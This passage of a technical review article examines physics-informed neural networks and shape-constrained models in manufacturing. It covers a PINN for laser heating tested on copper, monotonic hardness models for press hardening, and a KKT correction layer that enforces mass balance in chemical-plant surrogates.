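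The training procedure mattered as much, even though the objective included the heat equation every time. The usual method, Adam, adjusts the weights by following the slope of the objective. With Adam alone, the same design still had an error of 26 per cent after five times as many rounds. Switching after 2,000 rounds to L-BFGS, which also estimates the objective's curvature, gave an error of 18 per cent when each step used all the sample points, and 2.71 per cent when the steps used smaller sets that the program redrew as training stalled.

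The error is also sensitive to the factor of 1.5. It was 6.56 per cent at 1.25 and 4.51 per cent at 1.75. The plain formula, with a factor of 1, gave 9.67 per cent, which is worse than the 7.59 per cent of the ordinary parametric PINN. The obvious way to find a good factor is to test several against simulated temperatures, but the method is supposed to make those unnecessary.

A low training objective doesn't guarantee an accurate temperature field. The ordinary parametric PINN and the new design ended with residuals of similar size, yet the ordinary one's errors on three familiar alloys were almost three times as large. Lee and Jeong attribute this to the way the ordinary design represents the material properties. Such a gap is possible because the prediction error also obeys the heat equation, with the residual acting as a spurious heat source. If the residual is tiny but positive throughout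 the plate, it keeps adding a little heat everywhere, so the temperature error can build up while the mean squared residual stays small.

### The copper test

Lee and Jeong tested extrapolation on two metals that conduct heat far better than any in training, where conductivity went up to 50. These were AlSi10Mg, an aluminium alloy with a conductivity of 150, and copper, at 401. The table gives errors in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The single-metal PINN is a network without material inputs, and they trained it from scratch on each metal.

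| Metal | Conductivity | Single-metal PINN | Ordinary parametric PINN | New design | 300 K everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti-6Al-4V | 6.7 | 6.19 | 7.59 | 2.71 | 38.6 |
| Inconel 718 | 11.4 | 6.09 | 6.12 | 2.18 | 27.9 |
| Stainless steel 316L | 16 | 5.94 | 5.84 | 2.17 | 23.1 |
| AlSi10Mg | 150 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.75 | about 6 |
| Copper | 401 | 1.63 | 14.38 | 0.69 | about 2.4 |

On copper, the ordinary parametric PINN had an error of 14.38 ± 23.92 per cent, compared with 0.69 ± 0.14 per cent for the new design. The new design was also more accurate than the network trained on copper itself. Both parametric models used the same heat equation in the objective, the same sample points and the same range of hypothetical metals, so the better extrapolation came from something in the new design rather than from the equation alone.

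The spread of 23.92 is much larger than the average error and, because errors cannot be negative, this means that one of the five runs went badly wrong. Four runs with errors of around 3 per cent and one near 60 would produce these numbers. An engineer who trained the ordinary model once would most likely have got one of the better runs, and its results on the three familiar alloys would not have shown that the next run could be off by half.

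Anyone who knows the equation can compute the residuals for copper without knowing any copper temperatures, and this check could catch such a run. A large residual would expose the bad run, but a small one, for the reason above, would not prove that a run was good.

### How hard copper was

The error of 0.69 per cent at eight times the highest training conductivity makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it is a percentage of the temperature in kelvin. Copper carries heat away so fast that the laser hardly warms it, and Rosenthal's formula gives a rise of about 53 K above the starting 300 K. Lee and Jeong report that the new design's largest deviation on copper was below 10 K. A deviation near that bound would be almost a fifth of the rise but only 3 per cent of the temperature.

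The formula underestimates the temperature rise. With the correction factor, the rise is about 79 K, but the exact answer for a stationary beam of this bell-curve shape on a very thick block is ηP/(√(2π)·kr), or 133 K. That would make 10 K about 7.5 per cent of the rise, which is much better but still far above "under 1 per cent".

The last column of the table gives a fairer baseline, the error of a model that predicts 300 K everywhere. For the first three metals, these errors come from the collapsed runs, and for the other two they are rough estimates from the steady flow of heat through the plate. In a steady state, the average temperature rise of a plate with a cold underside is the absorbed power times the thickness, divided by twice the product of the conductivity and the area. For copper that is 3.7 K. Because the heat is concentrated around the beam, the root-mean-square rise is about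 twice as large, around 7 K, or 2.4 per cent of 304 K.

By this measure, the single-metal PINN's 1.63 per cent error on copper is poor, since ignoring the laser altogether would have given an error of 2.4 per cent. This PINN was a weak baseline, which Lee and Jeong took from an earlier study that sets the temperature scale by hand. On the three alloys inside the training range, the new design's error is about 7 to 9 per cent of the error from ignoring the laser. On both metals outside the range, it is nearly 30 per cent. The new design extrapolated far better than the ordinary design, but its relative error was roughly three to four times larger outside the range than inside. The percentages in kelvin show the opposite trend because the temperature rise being predicted shrinks faster than the error.

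High conductivity also makes the temperature field smoother. Networks learn smooth fields more readily than sharp ones, and Lee and Jeong found that errors near the beam fell as conductivity rose. So although copper's conductivity is far outside the training range, it is on the side where the problem gets easier. A metal with a conductivity of 1, just below the range, would produce a very sharp hot spot and might have been a harder test.

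The copper test doesn't involve any printing either. Copper melts at about 1,358 K, and this beam would leave it below 450 K. The aluminium alloy would not melt either. The beam has a radius of 1.5 mm, compared with 50 micrometres in the NIST tests that Zhu and colleagues used, and those tests put nearly 400 times as much absorbed power on each square millimetre. The model doesn't represent melting in the metals that would melt. It keeps their properties the same at every temperature and leaves out liquid flow, and Lee and Jeong name both as limitations. As with the welded walls, the reported errors are measured against a simulation, here of the same equation that trained the network, so they don't include the difference between that equation and a real melt pool.

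### Why the new design held up

Rosenthal's formula handled most of the extrapolation to copper. Dividing the temperature rise by ηP/(kr) cancels the conductivity in the heat equation and in the condition under the beam, apart from the small losses to air and radiation. The only material property left is the diffusivity, α = k/(ρc), which measures how fast heat spreads. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that copper's temperature rise is small, because the formula includes this effect exactly at any conductivity and the correction factor only rescales the result.

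The network then only has to capture the dependence on the diffusivity α. Copper's diffusivity is 116 mm²/s, about twice the highest value in the training range, 55.6. This is a much smaller extrapolation than the eightfold one in conductivity, though most of the imaginary metals in training had diffusivities closer to 6. The dependence also weakens as α grows. In copper, heat reaches the cold underside in a fraction of a second and the temperature field settles into a fixed pattern that moves with the beam, so doubling the diffusivity again would change little.

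This explains why extrapolation was possible at all, but the ordinary parametric PINN had the same scaling and still failed on copper, so the separate branch must account for the difference. A likely reason, which Lee and Jeong did not test, is how the inputs enter the network. They rescale each property so that the training range runs from −1 to 1, which puts copper's conductivity at about 16. Their units use the tanh function, which is nearly flat beyond 3. In the ordinary design, a first-layer unit adds the conductivity to the position and time before applying tanh, so an input of 16 can push the unit onto the flat part, where it no longer responds to position. In the new design, only the material branch receives the 16. Its units flatten out too, but they still output values between −1 and 1, the range the joining network received in training, and the position branch works as before.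 The aluminium alloy, at about 5 on the same scale, would disturb the ordinary design less, and that design's error on the alloy was only 3.25 per cent.

If this is right, the result came from two pieces of prior knowledge, a formula for the size of the answer and a network layout that keeps an unfamiliar material from disrupting how the network handles familiar positions, rather than from the penalty that gives PINNs their name. Since the training needed no temperature data, Lee and Jeong could also have raised the upper limit for conductivity from 50 to 450, which would have made copper a case of interpolation. That might have made the training harder, but a factory with a year of identical records doesn't have the option of avoiding extrapolation this way.

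### Leaving the training range in other directions

The mixed result on copper fits what researchers have found about PINNs in general. By 2023, several had reported that PINNs become inaccurate soon after the end of the time span they were trained on, and some suspected that fine detail in the solution was the cause. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained PINNs on the first half of a time span and tested them on the second half, for four standard equations. In all four, the error grew exponentially with time after the training period. For the two diffusion equations it started so small that the predictions stayed almost perfect, but for Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid forming a shock, the average error rose from 0.003 to 0.53. Once a network fitted the first half well, enlarging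 it, adding sample points or training it longer made no difference to its accuracy on the second half.

Fesser and colleagues traced the contrast to the mix of coarse and fine waves that makes up each solution. In their diffusion examples, the mix stays the same while the whole pattern fades. In Burgers' equation, the mix shifts as the shock forms, and the networks failed to predict that shift. PINNs extrapolated well even on patterns with many fine waves, as long as the proportions held. This is somewhat encouraging for heat, but the diffusing patterns in the study stayed in place as they faded. In metal printing, the hot spot moves with the laser and heat builds up behind it, and the laser may turn a corner that no sample point covered.

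Later results on new heating patterns are less encouraging. In *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026) studied an equation that can describe the steady temperature along a heated bar whose ends are held at fixed temperatures. They trained models on one family of heating patterns, such as sine waves up to a certain fineness, and tested them on 24 others. A model that learned only from data was accurate within its own family but often wrong outside it. A version with the equation in its training objective did much the same, and was less accurate even within its own family. They tested the physics-informed version only on this simple linear equation, but its failure there leaves little reason to trust the method on a melt pool.

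This means the copper result doesn't show whether Lee and Jeong's model works for a new laser path or scan speed. They held both fixed and left varying them for future work, but a printer changes its path on every layer.

### The missing rivals

Lee and Jeong compared their model only with other PINNs. The most informative comparison would have been with a network that had the same two branches and the same Rosenthal scaling, but was trained on simulated temperatures with no heat equation in its objective. If that network had done as well on copper, the equation's only benefit would have been to reduce the number of simulations needed.

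Because k cancels, an even simpler alternative would be to run the finite-element simulation for a handful of diffusivities, store the results, interpolate between them and rescale by the conductivity. This would cover every metal in the table, including copper, without a neural network. It would stop working once the properties varied with temperature or the metal melted, but so would the PINN in its current form.

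Lee and Jeong measure efficiency in rounds of training, and their model overtook the single-metal PINN after 4.4 per cent as many rounds. They do not compare its running time with that of a finite-element solver, the most obvious alternative. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on equations related to fluid flow, and judged 60 of them to have used a weak baseline. Some papers had compared a fast, rough network with a slow, precise solver, although a solver also runs faster when set to lower precision. Others had used a solver that specialists would not choose for the problem. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a better solver, the solver beat the network in seven.

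They excluded PINN papers from the figure of 60 in 76 because they considered it already well known that standard solvers beat PINNs at solving an equation whose terms are all given. They put the difference in speed at several orders of magnitude. A parametric PINN can make up for this because one long training run can serve many metals. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many metals somebody needs and how long one simulation takes. Simulating a plate with constant properties and no melting does not take much computation.

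In *PiGRAND*, Uhrich, Häntschel and Rahm (2026) provide some evidence from a real printer, using thermal images of small steel and nickel-alloy pyramids taken three times a second during printing. They represented the growing part as a set of points with links between neighbours. Small networks learned how readily heat passes along each link and how much escapes at the surface, and the model then moved heat from point to point in short time steps, much as a solver does. They trained it once on the images alone and once with added penalties, for instance on heat appearing from nowhere. On one layer of a print, the average relative error was 0.041 for a PINN, 0.003 for the model trained on images alone and 0.001 for the one with penalties.

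A rival without any physical penalty beat the PINN by a factor of more than ten when both were compared with measured temperatures. The rival still had some of the heat equation in its structure, because it could only pass heat between neighbours. The test was also lenient, because it covered a single layer, while Uhrich and colleagues trained across all the layers of a print. Adding the penalties barely changed how well the model fitted the images, with the data error going from 1.133 to 1.085 for one pyramid and from 1.062 to 1.067 for another. Uhrich and colleagues' measure of physical violations fell from about 1.6 to zero in both. Most of that improvement was inside the part, where the camera can't see, so nobody can say whether the temperatures there became more accurate or only more consistent with the physical constraints.

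They also timed the methods on a benchmark problem. The PINN took about 175 seconds and their own model took 54. OpenFOAM, a widely used free solver, was faster than both.

The case for learning is stronger when parts of the equation are unknown. A solver needs to know how much laser light the metal absorbs and where the beam is at each moment. Uhrich and colleagues had a printer with an irregular laser path and conductivities that changed with temperature, and they argue that nobody could have set up the right simulation for it. A PINN can fit an unknown such as the absorbed share alongside the temperatures if it has some measurements. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that PINNs have had some success with such problems, but note that conventional grid-based methods seem to do equally well.

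## Press hardening and glass bending: requiring trends that engineers know

No single equation gives the hardness of a pressed steel part. The hardness depends on how evenly the sheet heated, how much it cooled on the way to the press, and how the steel's crystals changed as the cold tool closed on it. Engineers who run such a press still know some trends, for instance that a longer handling time will not make the part harder. A trend like this contains much less information than the heat equation, but an experienced operator can state it in a sentence. *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge* (von Kurnatowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) builds such trends into models of two processes.

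### The two processes

In ordinary glass bending, a flat pane lies in a furnace until it softens and sags over an edge under its own weight. In the version studied, a laser also heats the glass along the bending edge and along one line 5.75 mm to each side of it, which speeds up the process and allows tighter bends. A stop underneath limits the angle to 90°, the target. Trials on the real process are cumbersome, so the study used simulations of 25 combinations of five furnace temperatures and five numbers of laser passes.

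In the press-hardening process, a robot carries each steel sheet from the furnace to the press, which quenches it, cooling it fast enough to form a hard crystal structure. The data are hardness measurements from real parts made at 60 combinations of settings, taken at six spots on each part. Process experts supplied the expected trends.

| Process | Input | Range | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
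| Glass bending | Furnace temperature | 480 to 560 °C | Angle rises |
| Glass bending | Laser passes | 40 to 50 | Angle rises |
| Press hardening | Furnace temperature | 871 to 933 °C | Hardness rises |
| Press hardening | Handling time beyond the robot's minimum of 10 s | 0 to 4 s | Hardness falls |
| Press hardening | Quenching time | 2 to 6 s | Hardness rises |
| Press hardening | Press force | 1,750 to 2,250 kN | No rule |

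### Fitting a curve under a sign condition

Their model is a polynomial, a sum of terms such as temperature squared times handling time, each with its own coefficient. The degree is the highest total power allowed in a term. With four inputs, a polynomial of degree 3 has 35 coefficients and one of degree 6 has 210. Ordinary fitting chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the data. The team added one condition for each input with a known trend:

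σⱼ · ∂ŷ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 at every point x in the range

Here ŷ is the prediction, xⱼ is the input, and σⱼ is +1 if the output should rise with that input and −1 if it should fall. The derivative is the slope of the prediction when only that input changes.

The condition must hold at every point in the range, but a range contains infinitely many points and a computer can enforce only a finite list of conditions. The team therefore used a loop, which starts by enforcing the condition on a coarse grid and fitting the polynomial. For each input, the program then searches the whole range for the point where the slope has the wrong sign by the largest amount. It adds these points to the list and fits again. When the search finds no more violations, the program checks a fine grid with 20 values per input (160,000 points for press hardening) and returns to the loop if any point fails. The hardness model needed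 246 rounds and ended with 1,372 conditions. Each fit is quick because minimising a squared error under linear conditions is a standard problem with a single best value.

This is nearly a hard constraint. The program allows small slopes in the wrong direction, but over the full span of an input they can add up to no more than 1 per cent of the range of measured hardness.

Suppose, as an invented example with one input, that parts quenched for 2, 4 and 6 seconds have hardnesses of 400, 450 and 455 HV. The parabola through these readings peaks at 458 HV after about 5.2 seconds and then falls. Its slope is most negative at 6 seconds, so the program adds a condition there and refits. The new parabola never falls, but it misses the three readings by about 1, 5 and 4 HV. A cubic has one more coefficient and can pass through all three without falling. This is why von Kurnatowski and colleagues could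 use 210 coefficients for 60 measured combinations. Without the conditions, infinitely many polynomials of that size would fit the data exactly, and most would swing widely between the measured points.

The conditions do not remove all implausible variation. Polynomials of degree 6 and above, fitted to five of the simulated glass angles, rose throughout but still varied implausibly between the readings, so the team chose degree 5 for that fit.

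### Errors on the training data

The rival methods correct a model after training. One of them, projection, replaces an ordinary fitted model with the closest one that obeys the trends. For the glass data, the ordinary model was a Gaussian process, a flexible method that fits a smooth surface to the readings. It had a bump at one corner, where the predicted angle fell even though the glass got hotter. Projection flattened the bump but left kinks and plateaus, and its RMSE was 1.25°. The polynomial trained to obey the trends was smooth and had an RMSE of 0.66°.

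For press hardening the difference was larger, 10.14 HV against 28.84 HV. The ordinary polynomial of degree 3 predicted that, at low furnace temperatures, hardness would fall until about 2.5 seconds of extra handling and then recover. Projection uses only the fitted curve, not the measurements, so this false dip lowered the corrected predictions around it. Training with the trends in place avoided this.

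However, these errors were all measured on the training data, so they can't show which model predicts better. With the team's settings, a Gaussian process reproduces simulated readings almost exactly, so the model with the bump would have had a lower training error than both alternatives. The hardness comparison is also uneven, because the unconstrained model started as a polynomial with 35 coefficients and the constrained model had 210. The team limited the unconstrained model to degree 3 because higher degrees overfitted, which is a fair reason. But a model with 210 coefficients should fit 60 readings more closely whether or not it predicts the next part well. The team could easily have tested prediction on the glass data by withholding the hottest row of the grid and predicting it from the other twenty points.

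The stop under the glass also implies a rule that the team did not impose, that no angle exceeds 90°.

### What a trend is worth in a gap and beyond the data

The team enforced the trends only between the lowest and highest value of each input in the data. Within those limits, a trend can be quite informative because it keeps the prediction between neighbouring readings. The table shows the hardness that the three invented readings allow at 5 seconds, which is between two of them, and at 8 seconds, which is past the last. It assumes the curve passes exactly through the readings.

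| Rules imposed | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any value | Any value |
| Hardness never falls | 450 to 455 HV | 455 HV or more |
| Hardness never falls, and each extra second adds less than the one before | 452.5 to 455 HV | 455 to 460 HV |

Past the last reading, the monotonicity constraint sets a lower bound on the curve but no upper bound. The rule about shrinking gains is a concavity constraint, which limits how the curve bends. It gives a useful upper bound here because the readings had almost levelled off. The equivalent rule did not help with the cooling part, because its temperature was still dropping steeply at the last reading.

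Even these limits hold at 8 seconds only if the engineer enforces the trends there. The formula 400 + 25(1 − u³) + 30(1 − u⁴), with u = (6 − t)/4, passes through all three readings, and between 2 and 6 seconds it rises with shrinking gains, as it should. It starts to fall at 8.5 seconds, and by 12 seconds it gives about 388 HV, less than for a part quenched for only 2 seconds. An engineer can enforce the trends over a wider range than the data cover. This would stop the fall, but the height of the curve beyond the data would still depend on the polynomial.

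The press-hardening expert expected each extra second of quenching to add less hardness, but the study fitted its model without that rule. At a press force of 1,750 kN, the predicted hardness levelled off anyway. With the highest force, a hot furnace and no extra handling time, the predicted gains instead grew with each second of quenching. This broke none of the conditions, because the hardness still rose. The same thing happens with the three invented readings, since every cubic that passes through them without falling curves upward again before 6 seconds. The team suggested either measuring more parts near those settings or adding the concavity constraint, which their loop could handle in the same way, but they did not refit the model with it.

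### Getting the rules out of an expert

An expert may not think to mention that a curve should level off, but will object to a plot in which it doesn't. Link, Poursanidis and colleagues (2022) use this in the procedure they describe in *Capturing and incorporating expert knowledge into machine learning models for quality prediction*. They train an ordinary model, show an expert some of its curves, let the expert sketch how the curves should look, and train a new model that conforms to the sketches. They repeat the last three steps until the expert finds nothing wrong.

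A model with five inputs can be plotted along infinitely many curves, so Link and colleagues choose two settings of the inputs, the one closest to the data overall and the one farthest away. They draw one curve per input through each setting, varying that input and holding the other four fixed, which makes ten plots. An unconstrained model is most likely to be wrong at the far setting.

Link and colleagues tried this on a finishing process in which a rotating brush with abrasive grains smooths a metal surface. They had 125 measured parts with roughness between 0.14 and 0.30 micrometres. The expert saw predictions of smoother surfaces than the process can achieve, and curves that bent the wrong way. The resulting rules kept the predicted roughness between 0.1 and 0.5 micrometres and made it fall with brushing time at a decreasing rate. For the speeds of the brush and the workpiece, the expert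 expected a best value in the middle of the range, which a monotonicity constraint can't express. The researchers therefore required a curve that bends upward and limited the rebound to half of the preceding drop. If roughness falls from 0.30 to 0.20 micrometres as the speed increases, it may climb back to 0.25 at most.

They also did what the earlier study had not, and tested the models on parts withheld from training. They split the data into ten portions and predicted each from the other nine. The constrained polynomial had an RMSE of 0.0260 micrometres, about the same as the 0.0272 of the ordinary polynomial that the expert had inspected. A Gaussian process with no rules had 0.0174, a third lower than the constrained model, although it bent the wrong way with workpiece speed. Link and colleagues call its errors slightly better, which seems generous to their own model. (Their other measure,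 the share of the variation explained, gives the opposite order, 0.83 for the constrained model and 0.74 for the Gaussian process. Averaging over ten small portions can produce such a reversal, so the gap is less certain than the errors suggest.)

The rules probably did not cause this loss, since the two polynomials performed alike. Polynomials may suit these data less well than a Gaussian process does, and testing a Gaussian process under the same rules would have settled the question. The test gives no evidence that the rules improved accuracy within the range, and work on other problems suggests that large gains there are unusual. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021), a study of programs that search for formulas, reports no significant difference within the training range between constrained methods and the best unconstrained ones, though the constraints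 helped produce models with the expected behaviour when the data were very noisy.

The expert wrote the rules after looking at curves fitted to all 125 parts, so some of what looks like prior knowledge may have come from the data. Rules that an expert writes down before seeing any curve are a more independent check.

### When a rule is false

A false rule introduces errors that are easy to miss. Suppose parts from a cool, a medium and a very hot furnace measure 440, 470 and 450 HV, because overheating slightly softens this steel. Under the rule that hardness never falls with temperature, the best possible fit is 440, 460 and 460. The model's prediction is 10 HV too low for the medium furnace and 10 HV too high for the hot one, so it recommends the hot furnace as no worse. Measuring a thousand more parts at each temperature would not correct this, whereas an unconstrained model would gradually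 find the peak.

More data make the fault visible. Random measurement errors average out over many parts, but errors of plus 10 and minus 10 in neighbouring regions remain. An engineer can therefore check whether the errors lean to one side where the rule changes the fit. This works only where somebody has measured parts, because without measurements a false rule looks the same as a true one. Link and colleagues listed a method for uncovering conflicts between rules and data as future work, and expected such conflicts to appear mostly after production starts and data accumulate.

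An expert's rule can also be correct but encoded wrongly in the model. Coarser grains leave a rougher surface, so roughness should rise with grain diameter. However, the brushing data give the diameter as a mesh size from 400 to 800, and mesh numbers normally increase as grains get finer. In the published rule, roughness rises with this input. Anyone reusing the model would need to check whether larger values in the data mean coarser or finer grains.

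Other rules hold only for a time. A milling tool's wear can only increase as it cuts, and a network by S. Li and colleagues, described in the review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), has this rule built into the way it updates its internal state. The rule holds until someone fits a new tool, and then the model has to start again from zero.

### Networks that can only rise

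Polynomials become unwieldy with many inputs. A polynomial of degree 6 has 210 coefficients with four inputs and more than 8,000 with ten. Neural networks handle many inputs better, and there are two ways to make them follow a known trend.

The soft version adds a penalty for slopes with the wrong sign. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026), which estimates how far electronic power switches have aged, averages the squares of the wrong-signed slopes over the training records. The penalty does not slow down the trained network. But it applies only at the training records, so the slope can still have the wrong sign between them, where a trend is most useful.

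The hard version restricts the weights. A unit in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. If every weight is positive and the fixed curve never falls, then raising an input can't lower the unit's output. The next layer receives only inputs that have risen or stayed the same, so the argument repeats up to the final prediction. *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026), on how bonded layers crack apart, uses layers of this form:

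z = tanh(exp(W)·x + b)

Training can set W to any number, but the exponential turns it into a positive weight, and tanh always rises. To make hardness fall with handling time, an engineer would feed in the negative of the handling time. An input without a rule, such as press force, goes through a separate stream of ordinary weights, whose output feeds into the restricted stream. Press force can then shift the hardness curve in any direction without reversing the effect of temperature.

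This guarantee covers every input, inside the training range or not, because it follows from the signs of the weights rather than from checks at individual points. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) compared pairs of inputs whose predictions should come in a known order. Models with a built-in trend got none of 128,724 pairs in the wrong order, while unconstrained models failed on 38 to 40 per cent. Many of the pairs were chosen to provoke failures, but with random changes alone the unconstrained models still failed on 9 to 14 per cent in one setting and 32 to 41 per cent in another.

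A network with positive weights and ReLU units can't represent a hardness that levels off, because the slope of its prediction can't decrease as an input rises. Tanh units can represent it because they flatten at both ends, but this flattening can also make them hard to train. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) let the network adapt its units to the sign of each weight instead of forcing the weights to be positive, and report more stable training.

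Far from its data, such a network's prediction also stops changing, because every tanh unit has reached its flat part. This is about right for the effect of quenching time, since hardness does level off. If the real quantity keeps rising, the prediction still satisfies the required trend but is badly wrong.

### Outside the training range

In plastics extrusion, the predicted quantity can keep rising beyond the training range. A turning screw melts plastic and pushes it along a heated barrel, and the flow falls steadily as the pressure against the screw rises. In *Impact of domain knowledge on developing pumping models for single-screw extruders*, Herzog, Lehner and colleagues (2025) trained formulas on 3,026 simulated points that cover most conventional screws and tested them on 13,820 points outside that range. The scaled flow reached 2 in the training data and 15 in the test data. A model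 that predicted 2.1 where the flow was 15 could satisfy the monotonicity constraint and still be wrong by a factor of seven.

Herzog and colleagues rejected monotonicity constraints without testing them, arguing that software can check such rules only at sample points, which gives no support for extrapolation. That is true of the usual practice, but networks with positive weights need no sample points. A stronger objection, which the flow figures illustrate, is that these constraints fix the direction of a trend but not its size. Predictions outside the range did improve when a theoretical approximation described the flow and the learned formula supplied only the correction. The improvement was substantial where the flow curves were strongly nonlinear. For gentler curves, the formulas that used only the dimensionless data were the most efficient choice.

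Adding curvature to the trend narrows the possibilities, as it did for the invented hardness readings at 8 seconds. *Shape-Preserving Networks* (Suau, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) builds both into a network. For a rising output, a small network produces a number at each value of an input, a fixed function makes it positive, and the program adds these numbers up from the lower end of the range, so the total can only rise. Summing twice also controls the curvature, because the first total sets the slope and the second sets the prediction. The guarantee holds over a range that the engineer chooses beforehand, which can be wider than the range of the data.

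They tested the design on simulated functions, a pendulum and the power use of a real industrial chiller, and report that its predictions stayed physically plausible outside the training data, where standard networks diverged. Plausible here means that the predictions had the right shape, but an engineer deciding whether to run a chiller or a press beyond its recorded settings also needs to know the size of the error, which the trend and curvature only limit.

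## A chemical plant: making predictions obey the mass balance exactly

When a chemical plant runs steadily, the mass leaving it each hour equals the mass entering. This rule constrains amounts, whereas a known trend constrains only the direction of change. Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, built the rule into a neural network so that every prediction satisfies it.

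One of their test cases is a plant that turns methanol and ethanol into dimethyl ether (DME) and diethyl ether (DEE). The network's inputs are the flows of methanol, ethanol and water in the feed, and the flow of the purge, a stream drawn off during the process. It predicts the total flows of the DME, DEE and waste-water streams, and the amount of each ether in its own stream. The feed minus the purge must equal the sum of the three total flows.

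An ordinary network has no constraint linking those flows. Its last layer computes each output with a separate set of weights, and training moves each output towards its recorded value. The remaining errors need not cancel, so the predicted outlet flows may add up to 99 or 102 kg for every 100 kg that goes in.

An error of that size can grow when engineers link several models. Suppose a plant takes in 100 kg/h of fresh feed and recycles 95 per cent of a reactor's output to the reactor's inlet. The reactor then handles 2,000 kg/h. If its surrogate predicts 2 per cent more mass leaving than entering, the calculated flow settles at about 3,200 kg/h. Optimisation makes the problem worse because a program searching for the most profitable settings will favour those where the network predicts product from nothing. Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026) add in *PL-KKT-hPINN* that such a search often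 ends in poorly sampled regions, where the surrogate has to extrapolate.

### The correction layer

Chen and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its output. Let x be the inputs and ŷ the raw prediction, and write the balances as Ax + By = b, where A, B and b hold fixed numbers. The corrected prediction is the point closest to ŷ that satisfies the balances:

minimise ½‖y − ŷ‖² subject to Ax + By = b

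The standard conditions for such a minimum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, introduce one extra unknown per balance, collected in λ:

y − ŷ + Bᵀλ = 0 and Ax + By = b

The first equation gives y = ŷ − Bᵀλ. Substituting this into the second gives BBᵀλ = Ax + Bŷ − b, which has a single solution as long as no balance repeats another. The corrected prediction is therefore

ỹ = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Ax + Bŷ − b)

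The last bracket is the imbalance in the raw prediction, and the matrices in front of it distribute that imbalance among the outputs. These matrices never change, so the program computes them once and adds them to the network as fixed layers. Chen and colleagues call the result KKT-hPINN, where the h stands for "hard".

In a hypothetical plant with one feed and two outlets, the feed is 100 kg/h, and the network predicts 60 kg/h of product and 30 kg/h of waste water. Here A = −1, B = (1 1) and b = 0, so the imbalance is −10 kg/h and BBᵀ = 2. The layer adds 5 kg/h to each outlet and returns 65 and 35. If the true flows are 70 and 30, the total squared error falls from 100 to 50, but the waste-water prediction, which was correct, is now off by 5 kg/h.

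### Why the total error cannot grow

Let y* be the true outputs. Both y* and ỹ satisfy the balances for the same x, so B(ỹ − y*) = 0. The correction is ŷ − ỹ = Bᵀλ, and its product with the remaining error is λᵀB(ỹ − y*), which is also zero. The correction and the remaining error are therefore at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖ŷ − y*‖² = ‖ŷ − ỹ‖² + ‖ỹ − y*‖²

In the example, this is 100 = 50 + 50. The squared error always falls by the squared length of the correction. The argument doesn't depend on the training data, so it also holds for feed rates that were not in that data.

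The improvement can still be trivial. If the true outlets were 10 and 90, the correction would again reduce the squared error by exactly 50, from 6,100 to 6,050. The balance fixes the sum of the outlets but contains no information about the split, which is usually what operators need to know. Dake and colleagues saw the same limitation in their vinyl acetate hybrid model, whose recommended settings were poor even though it conserved mass exactly.

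The guarantee also covers only the total error, and sharing the correction equally can change a small stream by a large fraction of its flow. If two flows must sum to 100, predictions of 89 and 1 become 94 and 6. Predictions of 108 and 1 become 103.5 and −3.5, which balance exactly but include a negative flow. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) includes weights in the problem, so an engineer can make the layer adjust a trusted prediction less. The guarantee then applies to the weighted error.

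### Biased meters and missing streams

The proof assumes that the true outlet flows satisfy the balance as the layer computes it. Suppose the feed meter reads 100 kg/h when the real feed is 90, and the outlets really are 60 and 30. If the network correctly predicts 60 and 30, the layer changes the predictions to 65 and 35. An unmeasured vent that carries off 10 kg/h causes the same error even if the feed meter is perfect. In both cases the plant conserves mass, but the measured feed doesn't equal the sum of the two outlet flows.

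As with the false hardness rule, more data won't help, because the constrained network can't fit any record whose outlets add up to 90 when the feed reading is 100. The engineer also loses a warning, because a plain network's persistent shortfall of 10 would have pointed to a leak or a bad meter. The constrained network's raw output can't replace that warning. The layer removes the imbalance before training compares the prediction with the data, so training never corrects it and its size means little. It is safer to compute the imbalance of the measured records before training.

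In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) use a toy problem that shows how enforcing a false rule worsens predictions. They trained networks on y = x² for x between 1 and 2, under the limit that y may not exceed x, which almost every data point breaks. The mean squared error on validation data was 0.028 for the plain network and 0.986 for the hard-constrained one, roughly the error of the line y = x. The second error is 35 times the first, though they call the two comparable.

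Random noise is a milder problem than a meter that always reads high. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* (2026) describes tests on simulated batch reactors with 5 per cent random noise. The noisy data are more like real plant data than clean data are, but they don't include a consistent error like the meter's.

### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues generated their data with Aspen Plus, a commercial process simulator, and discarded every run whose balances did not close within a tight tolerance. That rules out both faults just described. They had about 1,200 runs of the ether plant and about 5,000 of a pair of distillation columns that separate heptane from toluene. They compared a plain network, the same kind of network with the correction applied only after training, a soft-constrained network that penalizes the imbalance,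 and KKT-hPINN, which uses the layer throughout training. The table gives the RMSE on unseen runs, in thousandths of each variable's largest value, averaged over ten trainings.

| Model | Ether plant | Distillation columns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.04 ± 0.26 | 4.29 ± 0.89 |
| Plain network, corrected after training | 1.02 ± 0.25 | 4.28 ± 0.89 |
| Soft constraint | 4.20 ± 0.33 | 15.55 ± 2.04 |
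| KKT-hPINN | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 3.50 ± 0.20 |

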